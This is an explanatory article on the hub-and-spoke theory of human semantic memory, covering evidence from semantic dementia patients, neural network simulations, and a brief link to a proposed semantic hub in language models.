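# The hub-and-spoke theory of human semantic memory as a precedent for a semantic hub in AI models

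## What does the hub-and-spoke theory claim?

The hub-and-spoke theory is a cognitive neuroscience account of how the human brain stores general knowledge about the world. According to the theory, regions specialised for sight, sound, speech, action and other kinds of information (the spokes) each hold part of what a person knows about a thing, and a single region at the front of the temporal lobes (the hub) joins these parts together. Its best-known statement is a 2007 paper by the neuropsychologist Karalyn Patterson and colleagues. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), the computer scientists Wu, Yu and colleagues drew on the theory to argue that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also form a semantic hub.

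### Semantic memory

Semantic memory is general knowledge of objects, words, people and facts. Psychologists distinguish it from episodic memory, which is memory of particular events in one's own life. Knowing that a scallop is an edible sea creature is semantic memory, while remembering that one ate scallops for supper last night is episodic memory. Few people remember when or where they learned that scallops are edible, but this doesn't weaken their knowledge.

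Much nonverbal behaviour also depends on semantic memory. To spread jam on bread, a person has to recognise the jar and the knife, expect the jam to be sticky and the knife to be rigid before touching either, and grip the knife in a way that suits scooping. Researchers also call semantic memory "conceptual knowledge", and they use "concept" to mean what a person knows about one kind of thing.

Hardly any researchers dispute that the brain stores such knowledge across many areas, with the look of a scallop in one place and its taste in another. They disagree about whether these scattered pieces and the links between them are enough to make a concept.

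### Concepts as links

On the usual reading, the nineteenth-century neurologists Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert thought that links between areas of the brain were enough to produce concepts. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, reduces their model to three assumptions. The first is that concepts are built from engrams, which are stores of information in the areas of cortex that handle the corresponding sense, movement or words. The second is that all the engrams connect with one another, and the third is that a concept is the joint activity of its engrams. When a person tastes an apple, the engram for the taste activates the others, and the person recalls the apple's shape, likely colour, name and seeds, and how to peel it. In this model, no single place in the brain holds the concept of an apple, so Wernicke and Meynert expected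 only very widespread damage, as in dementia, to destroy concepts in general.

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, read Wernicke differently. They quote his account of the concept of a rose, in which repeated experience ties an image of touch to a visual image until either can call up the whole concept. But they also credit him with proposing that association areas mediate between the sensory regions, and with predicting that damage to those areas would cause a general loss of meaning, so on their reading he partly anticipated the hub. The difference is a little odd because Lambon Ralph is an author of both papers. It matters little to the modern debate, though "Wernicke–Meynert" is evidently a loose label for the view that concepts need no hub.

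That view is now called distributed-only. Talking Brains' *semantics and brain more on atl as hub* (2008), a blog post written for a class, reproduces the figure in which Patterson and colleagues compare it with their own proposal. In one panel the sensory and motor areas connect directly, and in the other a single hub coordinates the connections. In brain imaging studies, thinking about how a thing moves, sounds or feels in the hand activates the cortex that handles movement, sound or manipulation. These results give the distributed-only view a good deal of support, but they fit the hub-and-spoke theory equally well, because both views include those regions, and they count against theories that leave them out.

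The neurologist Antonio Damasio took a position between these two in *The Brain Binds Entities and Events by Multiregional Activation from Convergence Zones* (1989). He started from what he called the binding problem, which is how people perceive and recall one coherent thing when the brain represents its properties in many widely separated regions. His solution was the convergence zone, an area where projections from several sensory and motor regions meet. *The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self*, a robotics paper that borrows the idea, describes how it works. During learning, signals from the separate regions converge on the zone. During recall, activity in one region, such as the sight of a dog, reaches the zone, and the zone's outgoing connections reactivate the other regions, so the person also recalls the bark and the feel of the fur. According to *From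 Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, a history of ideas about memory, the zone stores only a code for the binding, and the features stay in the sensory and motor cortex.

A convergence zone is much like a hub, but the two theories disagree about how many there are and what each one serves. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1997), in *A neural basis for the retrieval of conceptual knowledge*, asked 116 people with damage to one side of the brain, and 55 matched controls, to recognise persons, animals and tools by sight. Trouble recognising persons was associated with damage near the tip of the right temporal lobe. Trouble with animals was associated with damage further back, in visual areas on the inner side of both hemispheres and on the underside of the right temporal lobe, and trouble with tools was associated with damage where the left occipital, temporal and parietal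 lobes meet. Tranel and colleagues concluded that knowledge of different categories depends on partly separate systems. On this view, the front of the temporal lobe specialises in individual people rather than serving all concepts.

The evidence is less direct than it looks. The experiment presented every item visually, so some of the lesions may have disrupted the route from vision to knowledge without damaging the knowledge itself. Every lesion was also on only one side of the brain, and if a hub spans both sides, damage to one may leave it partly working.

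### The theory's four claims

Hub-and-spoke theorists place their view between two older kinds of account. Embodied accounts treat a concept as a direct reflection of verbal and non-verbal experience. This easily explains where concepts come from, but it explains less well how people sort things correctly when appearances mislead. Symbolic accounts address that difficulty by proposing that the mind manipulates symbols independent of experience, but they leave unclear how the symbols arise or how the symbol for a lemon becomes linked to the qualities yellow and sour. The hub-and-spoke theory keeps experience as the raw material for concepts and adds a representation that the brain learns from that experience.

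Four claims make up the proposal. They can fail separately.

The spokes store knowledge of features. Visual cortex stores what a lemon looks like, and regions for action store how to squeeze it, much as Wernicke and Meynert thought. Some critics describe the theory as claiming that the hub holds everything. Lambon Ralph rejects this as a false contrast, because the hub and the relevant spokes produce a concept together. When someone sees the outline of an elephant, activity passes from the visual spoke to the hub, and then to the other spokes, which fill in the name, the colour and the way it walks.

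The theory claims that a single hub serves all modalities and all categories. The same units take part whether a person hears the word "elephant" or sees the animal, and whether the concept is an elephant, a corkscrew or a promise. Damasio's theory instead proposes several convergence zones.

The hub lies in the anterior temporal lobes (ATLs), the front parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. In *Coherent concepts are computed in the anterior temporal lobes*, Lambon Ralph, Sage and colleagues (2010) give two anatomical reasons for thinking the region is suited to being a hub. It has wide connections to other temporal, parietal and frontal regions, so different streams of information can meet there. It is also not part of any single sensory or motor system, which would otherwise dominate it.

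The claim that there is one hub is separate from the claim about where it is. Talking Brains reports an objection that Mary Louise Kean raised in the class. Even if damage to the ATLs does destroy concepts of every kind, the region might contain parallel circuits, each doing the same sort of integration for its own domain, as parallel circuits in the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) do. A disease that destroyed the whole region would destroy all the circuits, and the result would look just like the loss of a single hub. The objection seems logically right, so locating the damage cannot by itself establish that there is only one hub.

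The hub contains no features. In the 2007 version, it codes only how similar concepts are to one another. Scallops and prawns look and feel different in nearly every way, but they are alike in meaning, so the hub's pattern of activity for a scallop is close to its pattern for a prawn. The scallop pattern is further from the pattern for a saucer, even though a scallop shell is shaped more like a saucer than like a prawn. Nothing in the hub stands for "edible", but the scallop pattern allows the speech spoke to produce that word when someone asks. Rogers and colleagues had already built a computer model with this property, in which the similarities among the learned representations differed from those in vision alone or language alone. Coding similarity this way would help people generalise. For example, a cook who learns that prawns spoil quickly will be wary of old scallops without any visual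 evidence.

### Transmodal and amodal

The 2007 paper called the hub amodal, while later papers mostly call it transmodal, which is a weaker claim. A region is transmodal if every modality engages it and it draws on them all. It is amodal if it also codes information in a format that belongs to no modality. A region could respond to pictures, speech and touch and still keep traces of each in its code, which would make it transmodal but not amodal.

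Barsalou, a leading advocate of embodied accounts, describes a proposal of this kind by Binder in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*. Binder proposes that convergence zones compress information from several modalities into more abstract representations. These representations usually retain information about what they compress, and they become amodal symbols only at the limit of abstraction.

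Lambon Ralph says the change from "amodal" to "transmodal" was partly to avoid misunderstanding. He and his colleagues had used "amodal" to stress that the hub links the modalities and belongs to none of them, but other researchers took it to mean that the hub used symbols cut off from experience. Another reason was that the evidence had begun to favour a graded hub, in which parts of the ATL respond more strongly to the modalities they are best connected to. This fits a transmodal hub better than a strictly amodal one. Findings that pictures, words and sounds all engage the ATLs therefore support the transmodal claim but leave open whether the hub is strictly amodal.

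### What damage to the hub should do

If all communication between the spokes passes through one hub, damage to that hub should impair every task that requires knowledge of a concept. The impairment should appear whether the input is an object, a word or a sound, whether the person responds by speaking, drawing or using the object, and whether the concept concerns a living thing, a man-made object or an abstract idea. On the usual reading, Wernicke and Meynert would expect such a general loss only from damage across much of the brain, and on Damasio's view a local lesion should impair some categories more than others. Damage to the input pathway from a single sense should impair understanding only through that sense. Patients with word deafness, for instance, have difficulty understanding a word they hear, but can retrieve everything about the same concept once they read the word or see a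 picture.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues also predict that a patient with a damaged hub and intact spokes should categorize things mainly by surface similarity. Such a patient might mistakenly say that a hairless cat is not a cat and that a chihuahua is one.

The predicted impairment can be uneven, although some researchers have taken the theory to predict equal impairment everywhere. Lambon Ralph points out that the relation between a word and its meaning is arbitrary, while an object's appearance gives some clue to what it is, so the same damage to the hub should impair performance with words more than with pictures. Patients whose knowledge is intact may also fail a test of meaning because they lack semantic control, the ability to select the knowledge that suits the present task. For example, playing a piano and moving one across a room require quite different parts of what a person knows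 about pianos. The best natural test of the theory is therefore a disease that damages the ATLs and spares most other abilities. Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease centred on both ATLs, comes close.

### Language models

A language model works on text in pieces called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model thus produces 640 hidden states, and researchers can measure the distance between any two of them. After the final layer, the model compares the last hidden state, *h*, with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary.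 If *O* is the matrix of those stored vectors, the probabilities for the next token are softmax(*Oh*), where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. An added component turns the image into vectors, which go through the same layers alongside the text vectors, so the model has hidden states for parts of a picture as well as for words. Engineers commonly build such a system on top of a model already trained on text, as Wu and colleagues note. Their semantic hub hypothesis is that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever their language or modality.

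## What do patients with semantic dementia show?

A patient whom researchers call Mr M developed semantic dementia in his late forties. While his wife was driving him through the countryside to visit a friend, he reminded her where to turn, although they hadn't travelled the route recently. Then he pointed at the sheep in a field and asked, "What are those things?" He could evidently see the sheep, put a sentence together and remember a road, but he no longer knew what a sheep was.

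### How the disease got its name

Neurologists had described patients with failing language and shrunken frontal and temporal lobes since the 1890s, and for most of a century such cases were called Pick's disease. In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who were losing their knowledge of objects and words but kept their memory for events and most other abilities. Doctors at the time could only call the cause a dementia of unknown origin. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, argues that this first report already captured the essence of the disease, including the fact that patients lose specific details before general ones. A patient may forget the difference between a goose and a swan well before forgetting that both are animals.

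Julie Snowden and colleagues named semantic dementia in 1989. They described three patients in their sixties whose language and visual recognition were breaking down, and they attributed both problems to a loss of semantic information. They also distinguished the condition from Alzheimer's disease. In 1992 John Hodges and colleagues adopted the name and described five patients. All five had marked atrophy (shrinkage) of the temporal lobes, but their perception, spatial abilities and non-verbal memory were strikingly good.

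Snowden attributed two problems to one cause, and the hub-and-spoke theory later built on that idea. The inference isn't trivial, because a patient who can't understand the word "sheep" and can't recognise a sheep might have two problems with separate causes. Most of the testing since then bears on whether the cause is shared.

### The damage

*A voxel-based morphometry study of semantic dementia* (Mummery, Patterson and colleagues, 2000) compared brain scans of six patients with scans of healthy people of the same age, one small cube of tissue at a time. The most consistent loss was at the left temporal pole, the tip of the lobe. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) made the same kind of comparison between 11 patients and 14 healthy people. The patients had lost grey matter in both temporal lobes,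 over a region about twice as large on the left as on the right, and the loss grew milder with distance from the pole. As the disease advances, atrophy increases on the less affected side and spreads backwards within the temporal lobes and forwards into the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes.

Strokes seldom cause this damage, because the blood supply of the left temporal pole tends to protect it. Silveri says this is why neurologists only recently added the region to their maps of language. Nineteenth-century neurologists who learned about the brain mainly from strokes had little chance to see what happens when this region is damaged.

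Perception, attention, reasoning, grammar and the sound structure of speech stay normal or nearly normal until late in the disease. Patients therefore talk fluently, but specific nouns and verbs drop out of their speech. Anand and colleagues describe how a patient may reply, when a doctor asks about his comprehension, with a grammatical sentence saying that he doesn't know what comprehension is. This selectivity makes the disease useful to the theory. When someone with good eyesight and reasoning fails to match a picture of a padlock to a picture of a key, the most likely explanation is that they have lost some knowledge of padlocks or keys.

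### Words, pictures and sounds

*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) gives the scores of 15 patients on four standard tests. In the naming test, the patient names 64 pictures. In word-picture matching, the examiner gives a word and the patient chooses one of ten pictures, 64 times. The other two tests are versions of the Pyramids and Palm Trees test, which has 52 items about association. For example, the patient sees a pyramid and decides whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with it. One version uses words and the other uses only pictures, so a patient can pass the picture version without understanding or producing any words.

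The scores of five of these patients appear below. The averages for healthy people come from *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, a study of stroke patients that includes the same tests.

| Person | Naming (of 64) | Word-picture matching (of 64) | Association, words (of 52) | Association, pictures (of 52) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy average | 62.3 | 63.7 | 51.1 | 51.2 |
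| MC | 50 | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| ATe | 10 | 58 | 44 | 47 |
| SJ | 11 | 51 | 32 | 45 |
| JCh | 33 | 46 | 36 | 40 |
| PD | 4 | 17 | 26 | 26 |

Guessing would give about 6 on the matching test and 26 on either association test, so PD had almost no semantic knowledge left. All 15 patients named fewer pictures than healthy people do. The three mildest cases scored in the normal range, or within a point of it, on the other three tests, and the remaining twelve scored below normal on all four.

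Patients have far more trouble naming pictures than matching words to them. ATe could name only 10 pictures but matched 58 words to pictures correctly. Trouble finding words is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because he also missed five items on the picture-only test, where healthy people miss about one. Rogers and colleagues suggest that naming is also harder because it takes a very precise representation to identify exactly which thing a picture shows, while someone choosing among ten pictures need only know enough to rule out the other nine.

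Eight of the 15 patients did better on the association test with pictures than with words, five did equally well on both, and two did worse with pictures by a single point. Hub theorists predicted that patients would do better with pictures. But SJ's gap of 13 points is large, and a theory with separate stores for verbal and visual knowledge would easily explain it.

Sounds are a useful third way to test meaning, since a bark is neither a word nor a picture. In the test used in *Verbal and non-verbal semantic impairment*, the examiner plays 22 sounds, such as musical instruments and sounds of nature, and the person picks the matching drawing from four. According to *Anatomical Correlates of Non-Verbal Perception in Dementia Patients*, patients with semantic dementia were the only dementia group who did poorly on tests of environmental sounds. There is less evidence for sounds than for words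 and pictures. *Identification of environmental sounds and melodies in syndromes of anterior temporal lobe degeneration* notes that researchers have studied words and visual objects intensively in this disease and other kinds of knowledge much less. Sound tests are also harder. Healthy people in the stroke study matched spoken words to pictures almost perfectly, scoring 47.8 out of 48, but scored only 41.2 out of 48 when matching sounds to pictures. A patient's low score on sounds is therefore hard to interpret without a healthy comparison group.

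Patients also lose knowledge of what everyday objects are for and what tastes and smells signify. Object use matters to the argument because patients can show knowledge through it without speaking or drawing. But the finger holes of a pair of scissors suggest where the fingers go, so a patient may handle scissors plausibly without knowing what they are. Some correct use is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge survives.

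### Drawing from a name

Anand and colleagues asked 19 patients to draw things from their spoken names. A name looks nothing like the thing it stands for, so the patients had to rely on their knowledge of the thing. The examiner started with a common animal such as a dog or cat and moved to rarer ones until the patient consistently said they didn't know what the animal was. Seven of the patients, who made their drawings in the 1990s, also drew objects such as scissors and planes.

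Some patients could still draw things but got their distinguishing features wrong. One patient at first drew a duck with a beak and two legs. A year later, he was drawing ducks with four legs and squarish bodies. Another patient's cat and horse grew steadily more alike over two years. The horse lost its mane, then its upright ears and its tail, until size was the main difference. A third drew a recognisable camel, giraffe and rhinoceros, but two years later drew a cat, an elephant and a duck on almost the same plan, with only the trunk distinguishing the elephant. One patient drew a plane with four wings in the same style as his tiger's legs.

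These patients added features as well as forgetting them. Nobody has seen a four-legged duck, so the extra legs must not come from a memory of ducks, and the obvious source is knowledge of animals in general. The same drift appears when patients work in the opposite direction, from picture to word. Hodges and colleagues showed one patient a picture of an elephant four times over a year and a half. He called it an elephant, then a horse, then a horse again, and finally an animal. His answers for a chicken were "chicken", "chicken", "bird" and "animal".

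When asked to draw a duck from its name, a patient who had lost only the meaning of the word "duck" might also draw a vague animal. Delayed copying avoids much of this problem. The patient sees a picture, the examiner takes it away, and the patient draws it about ten seconds later. Sasha Bozeat and colleagues used both methods in their 2003 paper *A duck with four legs*. Anand and colleagues report that typical features, such as an animal's four legs, lasted longest in delayed copies too, even though the patients had just seen the picture.

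The gradual loss suggests that the brain doesn't store each concept in a unit that either works or fails. If a few cells stood only for "horse", one might expect patients to lose the whole concept at once, but the horse in the drawings lost its mane first. The drawings aren't enough to determine how the brain encodes concepts, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge when they call for recordings of brain activity. The loss of the mane doesn't show that the hub stores manes, because in the 2007 version of the theory the visual spoke stores them, and a blurred pattern in the hub would no longer retrieve them.

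The study is mostly a set of examples. Different patients drew different animals, only three patients drew at three time points, and scoring a drawing is partly subjective. Anand and colleagues found signs that worse animal drawing was associated with less grey matter in the left inferior temporal gyrus, but they present this as exploratory.

### The same items fail

Low scores on several tests show that a patient has a broad problem, but not that the tests draw on one store of knowledge. The correlation between the word and picture versions of the association test, calculated from the 15 patients' scores, is about 0.84. A single store could produce a correlation that high, but so could separate verbal and visual stores that the disease damaged at the same rate.

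A better test is whether a patient fails the same items in different tasks. Suppose a patient fails 32 of 64 items when naming and 32 of the same 64 in another task. If the tasks draw on independent stores and all the items are equally hard, the patient should fail about 16 items in both by chance. If both tasks draw on one store, the two lists of failures should be nearly the same. When one task is easier, as matching a word to a picture is, the items failed in it should be a subset of those failed in the harder task. Studies that Rogers and colleagues review find that this kind of consistency is generally high in semantic dementia.

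Consistency also helps to separate lost knowledge from knowledge that a patient can't reach. The comparison group in the 2015 study was ten people with semantic aphasia, who had poor comprehension of both words and pictures after strokes in the left frontal, temporal or parietal lobes. Such patients are much less consistent about which items they fail. A well-chosen cue helps them considerably, which it couldn't do if the knowledge had gone, and it helps patients with semantic dementia much less. People with stroke damage do badly when a task makes heavy demands on semantic control, so their scores depend more on the task than on the item. In *Control the source*, a study of people with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, scores averaged about 96% on word-picture matching but 79% and 77% on harder tests of association with words and pictures. No two tests correlated significantly,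 although the two association tests came near it. (Scores bunched near the top of a test can't correlate strongly with anything, so the matching test contributes little to that comparison.)

Two separately damaged stores could also produce overlapping errors. Rare things are harder than common things in every task, so a patient with this damage would fail on kangaroos more than on dogs whichever store was tested. The overlap is evidence for a single store only if it is larger than familiarity and difficulty can explain.

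Some patients don't show the overlap. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category specific semantic impairments*, discuss people with a stable loss of knowledge who fail on some items in one modality and on different items in another. They argue that the simplest explanation is damage within two semantic systems. They also cite people with optic aphasia, who have trouble naming what they see, and similar cases for touch, which other researchers had taken as signs of separate verbal, visual and tactile systems. A hub theorist can reasonably attribute such cases to damage in a spoke or in a route between a spoke and the hub, but then the strong evidence for a single store comes from semantic dementia in particular, rather than from loss of semantic knowledge in general.

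### Which items survive

Familiarity, typicality and specificity predict what a patient with semantic dementia will still know. Familiarity is how often people encounter the thing. Typicality is how good an example of its category it is; a horse is a more typical mammal than a camel. Specificity depends on the task, and is how precisely the patient has to identify the thing, for example as an animal, a bird or a robin.

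The hub theory explains all of them in the same way. If the hub codes similar things with similar patterns, damage blurs those patterns together. The blurred pattern for a robin still lies among the patterns for birds, so the patient can say "bird", but it is no longer distinct enough for the patient to say "robin". Patients do better with typical animals, because most of what is true of similar animals is true of them too. They also do better with familiar animals, because experience has moved the patterns for those animals further from the patterns for similar ones. Computer simulations of damaged networks show the same effects.

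Typicality and familiarity usually go together in nature, since odd animals also tend to be rare. Rogers and colleagues separated the two with a set of 86 pictures. Some came in groups of three that were equally familiar but differed in typicality. Others came in pairs of the same kind, with one more familiar than the other, such as cheddar and brie or a lion and a panther.

Ten of the 15 patients could attempt the naming test. They named typical things better than atypical ones, whereas healthy people did the opposite and the stroke patients showed no effect of typicality. Familiarity also had a large effect when the patients with semantic dementia had to give specific names. Many of their errors were overly general names, such as "dog" for a Dalmatian, or failures to respond.

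Fourteen patients also sorted the pictures without speaking, first into animals, plants and man-made objects, and on another day into finer groups, such as creatures of land, water and air. The finer sorting was harder, especially for atypical things. Ambiguous cases such as penguins might have caused this, so Rogers and colleagues removed six of them. The patients still sorted 91% of the typical and moderately typical items correctly but only 64% of the atypical ones, compared with 98% for healthy people.

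Familiarity made no difference to sorting, as the blurring account predicts. A patient who has confused panthers with lions can still put both among the land animals, because sorting needs only a coarse distinction. Familiarity should help only when the task requires telling similar things apart. It did help in another matching test, in which the patient had to find the named thing among other pictures. Performance also fell as the wrong pictures became closer in meaning to the right one. For example, a cheetah was harder to find among other cats than among things that weren't animals.

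The stroke patients showed much of the same profile. They scored 69% on the same atypical items in the sorting test, close to the 64% for semantic dementia, and their matching results followed a broadly similar pattern. Rogers and colleagues expected this, since poor semantic control makes activity in the network noisy, and noise can blur patterns as damage does. So trouble with atypical and specific things isn't enough by itself to identify a damaged hub. The typicality effect in naming, the consistency of items and the small benefit from cues distinguish the two groups better.

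### Hairless cats and chihuahuas

Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2010) tested the prediction that a patient with a damaged hub would fall back on surface similarity. They gave 30 trials each to six patients with mild to severe semantic dementia and seven healthy people. Each trial began with the written name and a picture of a target, such as a cat. The person then pointed to every example of the target among nine new pictures. Each set had two or three examples, with a mixture of typical and atypical cases. The other pictures ranged from close lookalikes to unrelated things.

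An ordinary matching test has only one right answer, so nobody can tell why a patient picks the wrong picture. A patient who picks a chihuahua instead of a cat may think the chihuahua is a cat, or may have failed to recognise the real cat and chosen the next best thing. A test with several right answers distinguishes these errors. Patients overgeneralise when they accept the chihuahua as a cat and undergeneralise when they leave out the sphynx, a hairless cat.

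The patients made both errors. They made no errors on 41% of trials, only overgeneralised on 22%, only undergeneralised on 19% and did both on 18%. Even the mildest patient accepted more lookalikes than any healthy person, and the more severe patients also accepted things with only a partial resemblance. None of them had trouble rejecting unrelated pictures, so they weren't guessing. Overgeneralisation seemed to appear earlier in the disease than undergeneralisation, though Lambon Ralph and colleagues are cautious about this because healthy people also found the lookalikes slightly harder.

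They explain these errors by the shape of the concept's boundary. In appearance, a sphynx is far from other cats and a chihuahua is close to them, so the boundary around "cat" has to bend outwards to include the sphynx and inwards to exclude the chihuahua. A healthy hub can code this complicated boundary. As the hub degrades, the boundary becomes simpler and follows appearance, so patients exclude the sphynx and include the chihuahua.

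Lambon Ralph and colleagues consider a rival explanation that needs no hub, in which a concept is only a bundle of features and the disease removes features at random. Losing enough of the features that a sphynx shares with other cats would lead patients to exclude it from the category, and losing a chihuahua's distinguishing features could lead them to include it. They answer that the regions thought to store features mostly lie outside the damaged area, that patients keep shared features much better than distinguishing ones, and that a features-only theory can't easily explain both errors on the same trial.

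The point about shared features is the strongest of these. If patients mainly lose the features that distinguish one animal from another, the features-only theory predicts that they will accept a chihuahua as a cat, but not that they will reject a sphynx. The patients did both. The argument from errors on the same trial is weaker than it looks. Patients overgeneralised on 40% of trials and undergeneralised on 37%. They did both on 18% of trials, compared with the roughly 15% expected by chance if the two kinds of error were independent. Differences in severity between patients could probably explain the gap.

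The researchers showed a picture of the target along with its written name, because patients sometimes draw a blank on the name. A patient who had lost the meaning of "cat" altogether could therefore have chosen whatever looked most like the picture, and made both errors without having any boundary left to distort. That patient would still be relying on surface similarity, so the main prediction stands, but it is less certain that the patients had a simplified concept of a cat rather than hardly any concept.

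### Where the pattern is incomplete

Patients usually keep simple knowledge of numbers. The common explanation is that the parietal lobes, which the disease mostly spares, process quantity. If so, the claim that one hub serves all concepts needs an exception for numbers, or at least an explanation of why numbers don't depend on it. The exception would be narrow, because the disease impairs knowledge of living things, man-made objects and abstract ideas.

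Early damage is often worse on one side of the brain. Among the 19 patients who made drawings for Anand and colleagues, the atrophy was heavier on the left in 15, heavier on the right in two and roughly even in two. According to Silveri, left-sided disease tends to begin with trouble naming things and understanding words, and right-sided disease with trouble recognising faces, often alongside changes in social behaviour. This unevenness makes it harder to explain why patients do better with pictures than with words. The reason may be that words have an arbitrary relation to their meanings, or that most groups of patients have more damage on the left.

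Damage to one ATL does much less harm than damage to both. Surgeons sometimes remove part of one ATL to treat epilepsy, and their patients don't usually develop anything like semantic dementia. This fits a hub that spans both sides. But Anand and colleagues, whose patients all had damage on both sides, say it is an open question how far one side can compensate for the other.

### What follows from damage

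Patients with semantic dementia have fairly local brain damage but a general loss of semantic knowledge. This is evidence against the distributed-only view, which did not predict such patients. Its defenders can reply that the damage is wider than the scans suggest.

Neuropsychologists have traditionally been wary of drawing conclusions from symptoms that occur together, because a lesion can damage two neighbouring but unrelated systems at once. They prefer double dissociations, in which one patient fails task A but passes task B and another does the reverse. Silveri argues that co-occurring symptoms are better evidence in degenerative disease than in stroke. A stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, and the damage differs from patient to patient. A degenerative disease spreads along connected networks and affects particular kinds of cell, so when the same symptoms appear together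 in patient after patient, they probably result from damage to one functional system.

The argument is good, but it makes the hub harder to locate. If the disease follows a network, the whole network may be failing, and the area with the most obvious shrinkage may not be the hub. The argument also doesn't rule out the possibility Kean raised, that the ATLs contain several parallel circuits that the disease destroys together.

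Studies of these patients also can't show which part of the ATL matters. The region is large and the disease affects all of it to some degree, so semantic dementia alone won't reveal whether different parts do different jobs. Lambon Ralph and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results and suggest using brain imaging and magnetic stimulation to compare the parts.

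## Why would a semantic system need a hub?

Semantic dementia suggests that nearly all concepts depend on something they share, but it doesn't explain why a brain would have such a thing when the regions for sight, speech and action could connect directly to one another. Hub theorists answer with an argument about learning, which they have tested by training small neural networks and then damaging them.

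### Appearance and meaning

Things with similar meanings often look quite different. In *Concepts, Control, and Context*, Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018) say that the mapping from an object's observable properties to its conceptual significance is "complex and nonlinear", which is why theorists think the brain needs an additional layer. To illustrate nonlinearity, suppose the world contains only four objects, and we can see only whether each is yellow or white and whether it is round or long.

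| Object | Yellow? | Round? | "You can eat it" | True of this object alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | yes | no | yes | "It grows in bunches" |
| Egg | no | yes | yes | "A hen lays it" |
| Tennis ball | yes | yes | no | "It bounces" |
| Candle | no | no | no | "It has a wick" |

Of a banana, an egg, a ball and a candle, the banana and the egg are the two with similar meanings, because both are foods. Yet they have no visible features in common, while the banana has the same colour as the ball and the same shape as the candle.

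The two visual units could connect directly to a verbal unit for "you can eat it". The verbal unit would turn on when *y* × yellow + *r* × round + *b* is greater than zero, where each feature is 1 or 0 and learning can set *y*, *r* and *b* to any values. It should turn on for the banana, so *y* + *b* > 0, and for the egg, so *r* + *b* > 0. Adding these gives *y* + *r* + 2*b* > 0. It should stay off for the candle, so *b* ≤ 0, and for the ball, so *y* + *r* + *b* ≤ 0. Adding these gives *y* + *r* + 2*b* ≤ 0. The two sums contradict each other, so no amount of practice will make these direct links work for all four objects.

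Two units in between solve the problem. One turns on when an object has at least one of the visual features, and the other turns on only when it has both. The verbal unit then has to respond when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. The banana and the egg now produce the same pattern in the middle, although neither middle unit stands for edibility. (Telling the banana from the egg would take further units.)

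The example is contrived, because a real egg and a real tennis ball differ in dozens of visible ways, and direct links might do well with enough of those features. A more serious problem is that the argument supports having intermediate units, but not a single set shared by every modality. A brain could have separate sets between vision and speech, vision and action, and speech and action, each solving its own nonlinear problem.

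### Piecing experience together

The case for sharing depends on generalisation. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph, in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* (2021), point out that people rarely meet all of a thing's properties at once. Birds fly and lay eggs, but not at the same time, and a child may learn that birds have hollow bones only from a sentence in a science class. The learner has to combine many episodes, each supplying a few properties through one or two senses. The learner also has to apply what they learn in one setting to others. For example, someone bitten by a wolf in the woods should be wary of a wolf on a farm.

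If every episode changes the same units and connections, a sentence about one bird can alter the pattern that the sight of another bird produces. If a separate set of units handles each pair of modalities, episodes that involve only action and sound do not train the set that links vision and speech. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work on networks in which activity flows in only one direction. Those networks used structure common to several modalities only when information from every modality passed through the same units and weights at some point. Researchers call this result the convergence principle.

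### The 2004 network

The network that Rogers and colleagues published in 2004 has three layers. The visual layer has one unit for each visible property of an object, such as being round or having limbs. The verbal layer has units for names and for statements such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". The semantic layer lies between them and is the hub. Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic Cognition*, list 64 visual units, 40 name units, 111 statement units and 64 hub units. The hub units connect to one another and to every unit in the other layers. The visual and verbal layers have no direct connections, so anything that passes between them goes through the hub.

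Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1. To update a unit, the program multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and subtracts 2 to get *n*. The new activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ). Subtracting 2 keeps a unit nearly off unless other units drive it.

Rogers and colleagues wanted training patterns with realistic similarities, so they looked at how people describe and draw things. In one dataset, 20 people had listed the properties of 62 objects, and in another, eight people had drawn the same objects plus two more vegetables. Based on the lists, fruits formed their own group, well away from both animals and man-made objects, but based on the drawings, fruits were mixed in with man-made objects, presumably because an orange and a ball look much alike when drawn.

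Rogers and colleagues trained the network on 48 invented objects rather than directly on those data. There were eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools, with features that imitated the statistics of the data. They started with a template for each category and changed each feature with a probability of 0.2, so most birds have wings but an occasional bird lacks them. Each name has its own unit, so no two names are alike, just as "goose" sounds nothing like "swan". Some objects share a general name. For example, three of the birds are just called "bird".

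The network was trained to fill in everything about an object from one kind of information. The program set the visual units to an object's appearance, or the verbal units to its name or its description, and held them there while activity spreads for 12 updates. It then removed the input and let the network run for another 16 updates. During the last eight, it compared all the visual and verbal units with their correct values, then adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. After 400 passes through the patterns, every visual and verbal unit came within 0.05 of its correct value. The network could then produce an object's appearance, name and description from any one of the three.

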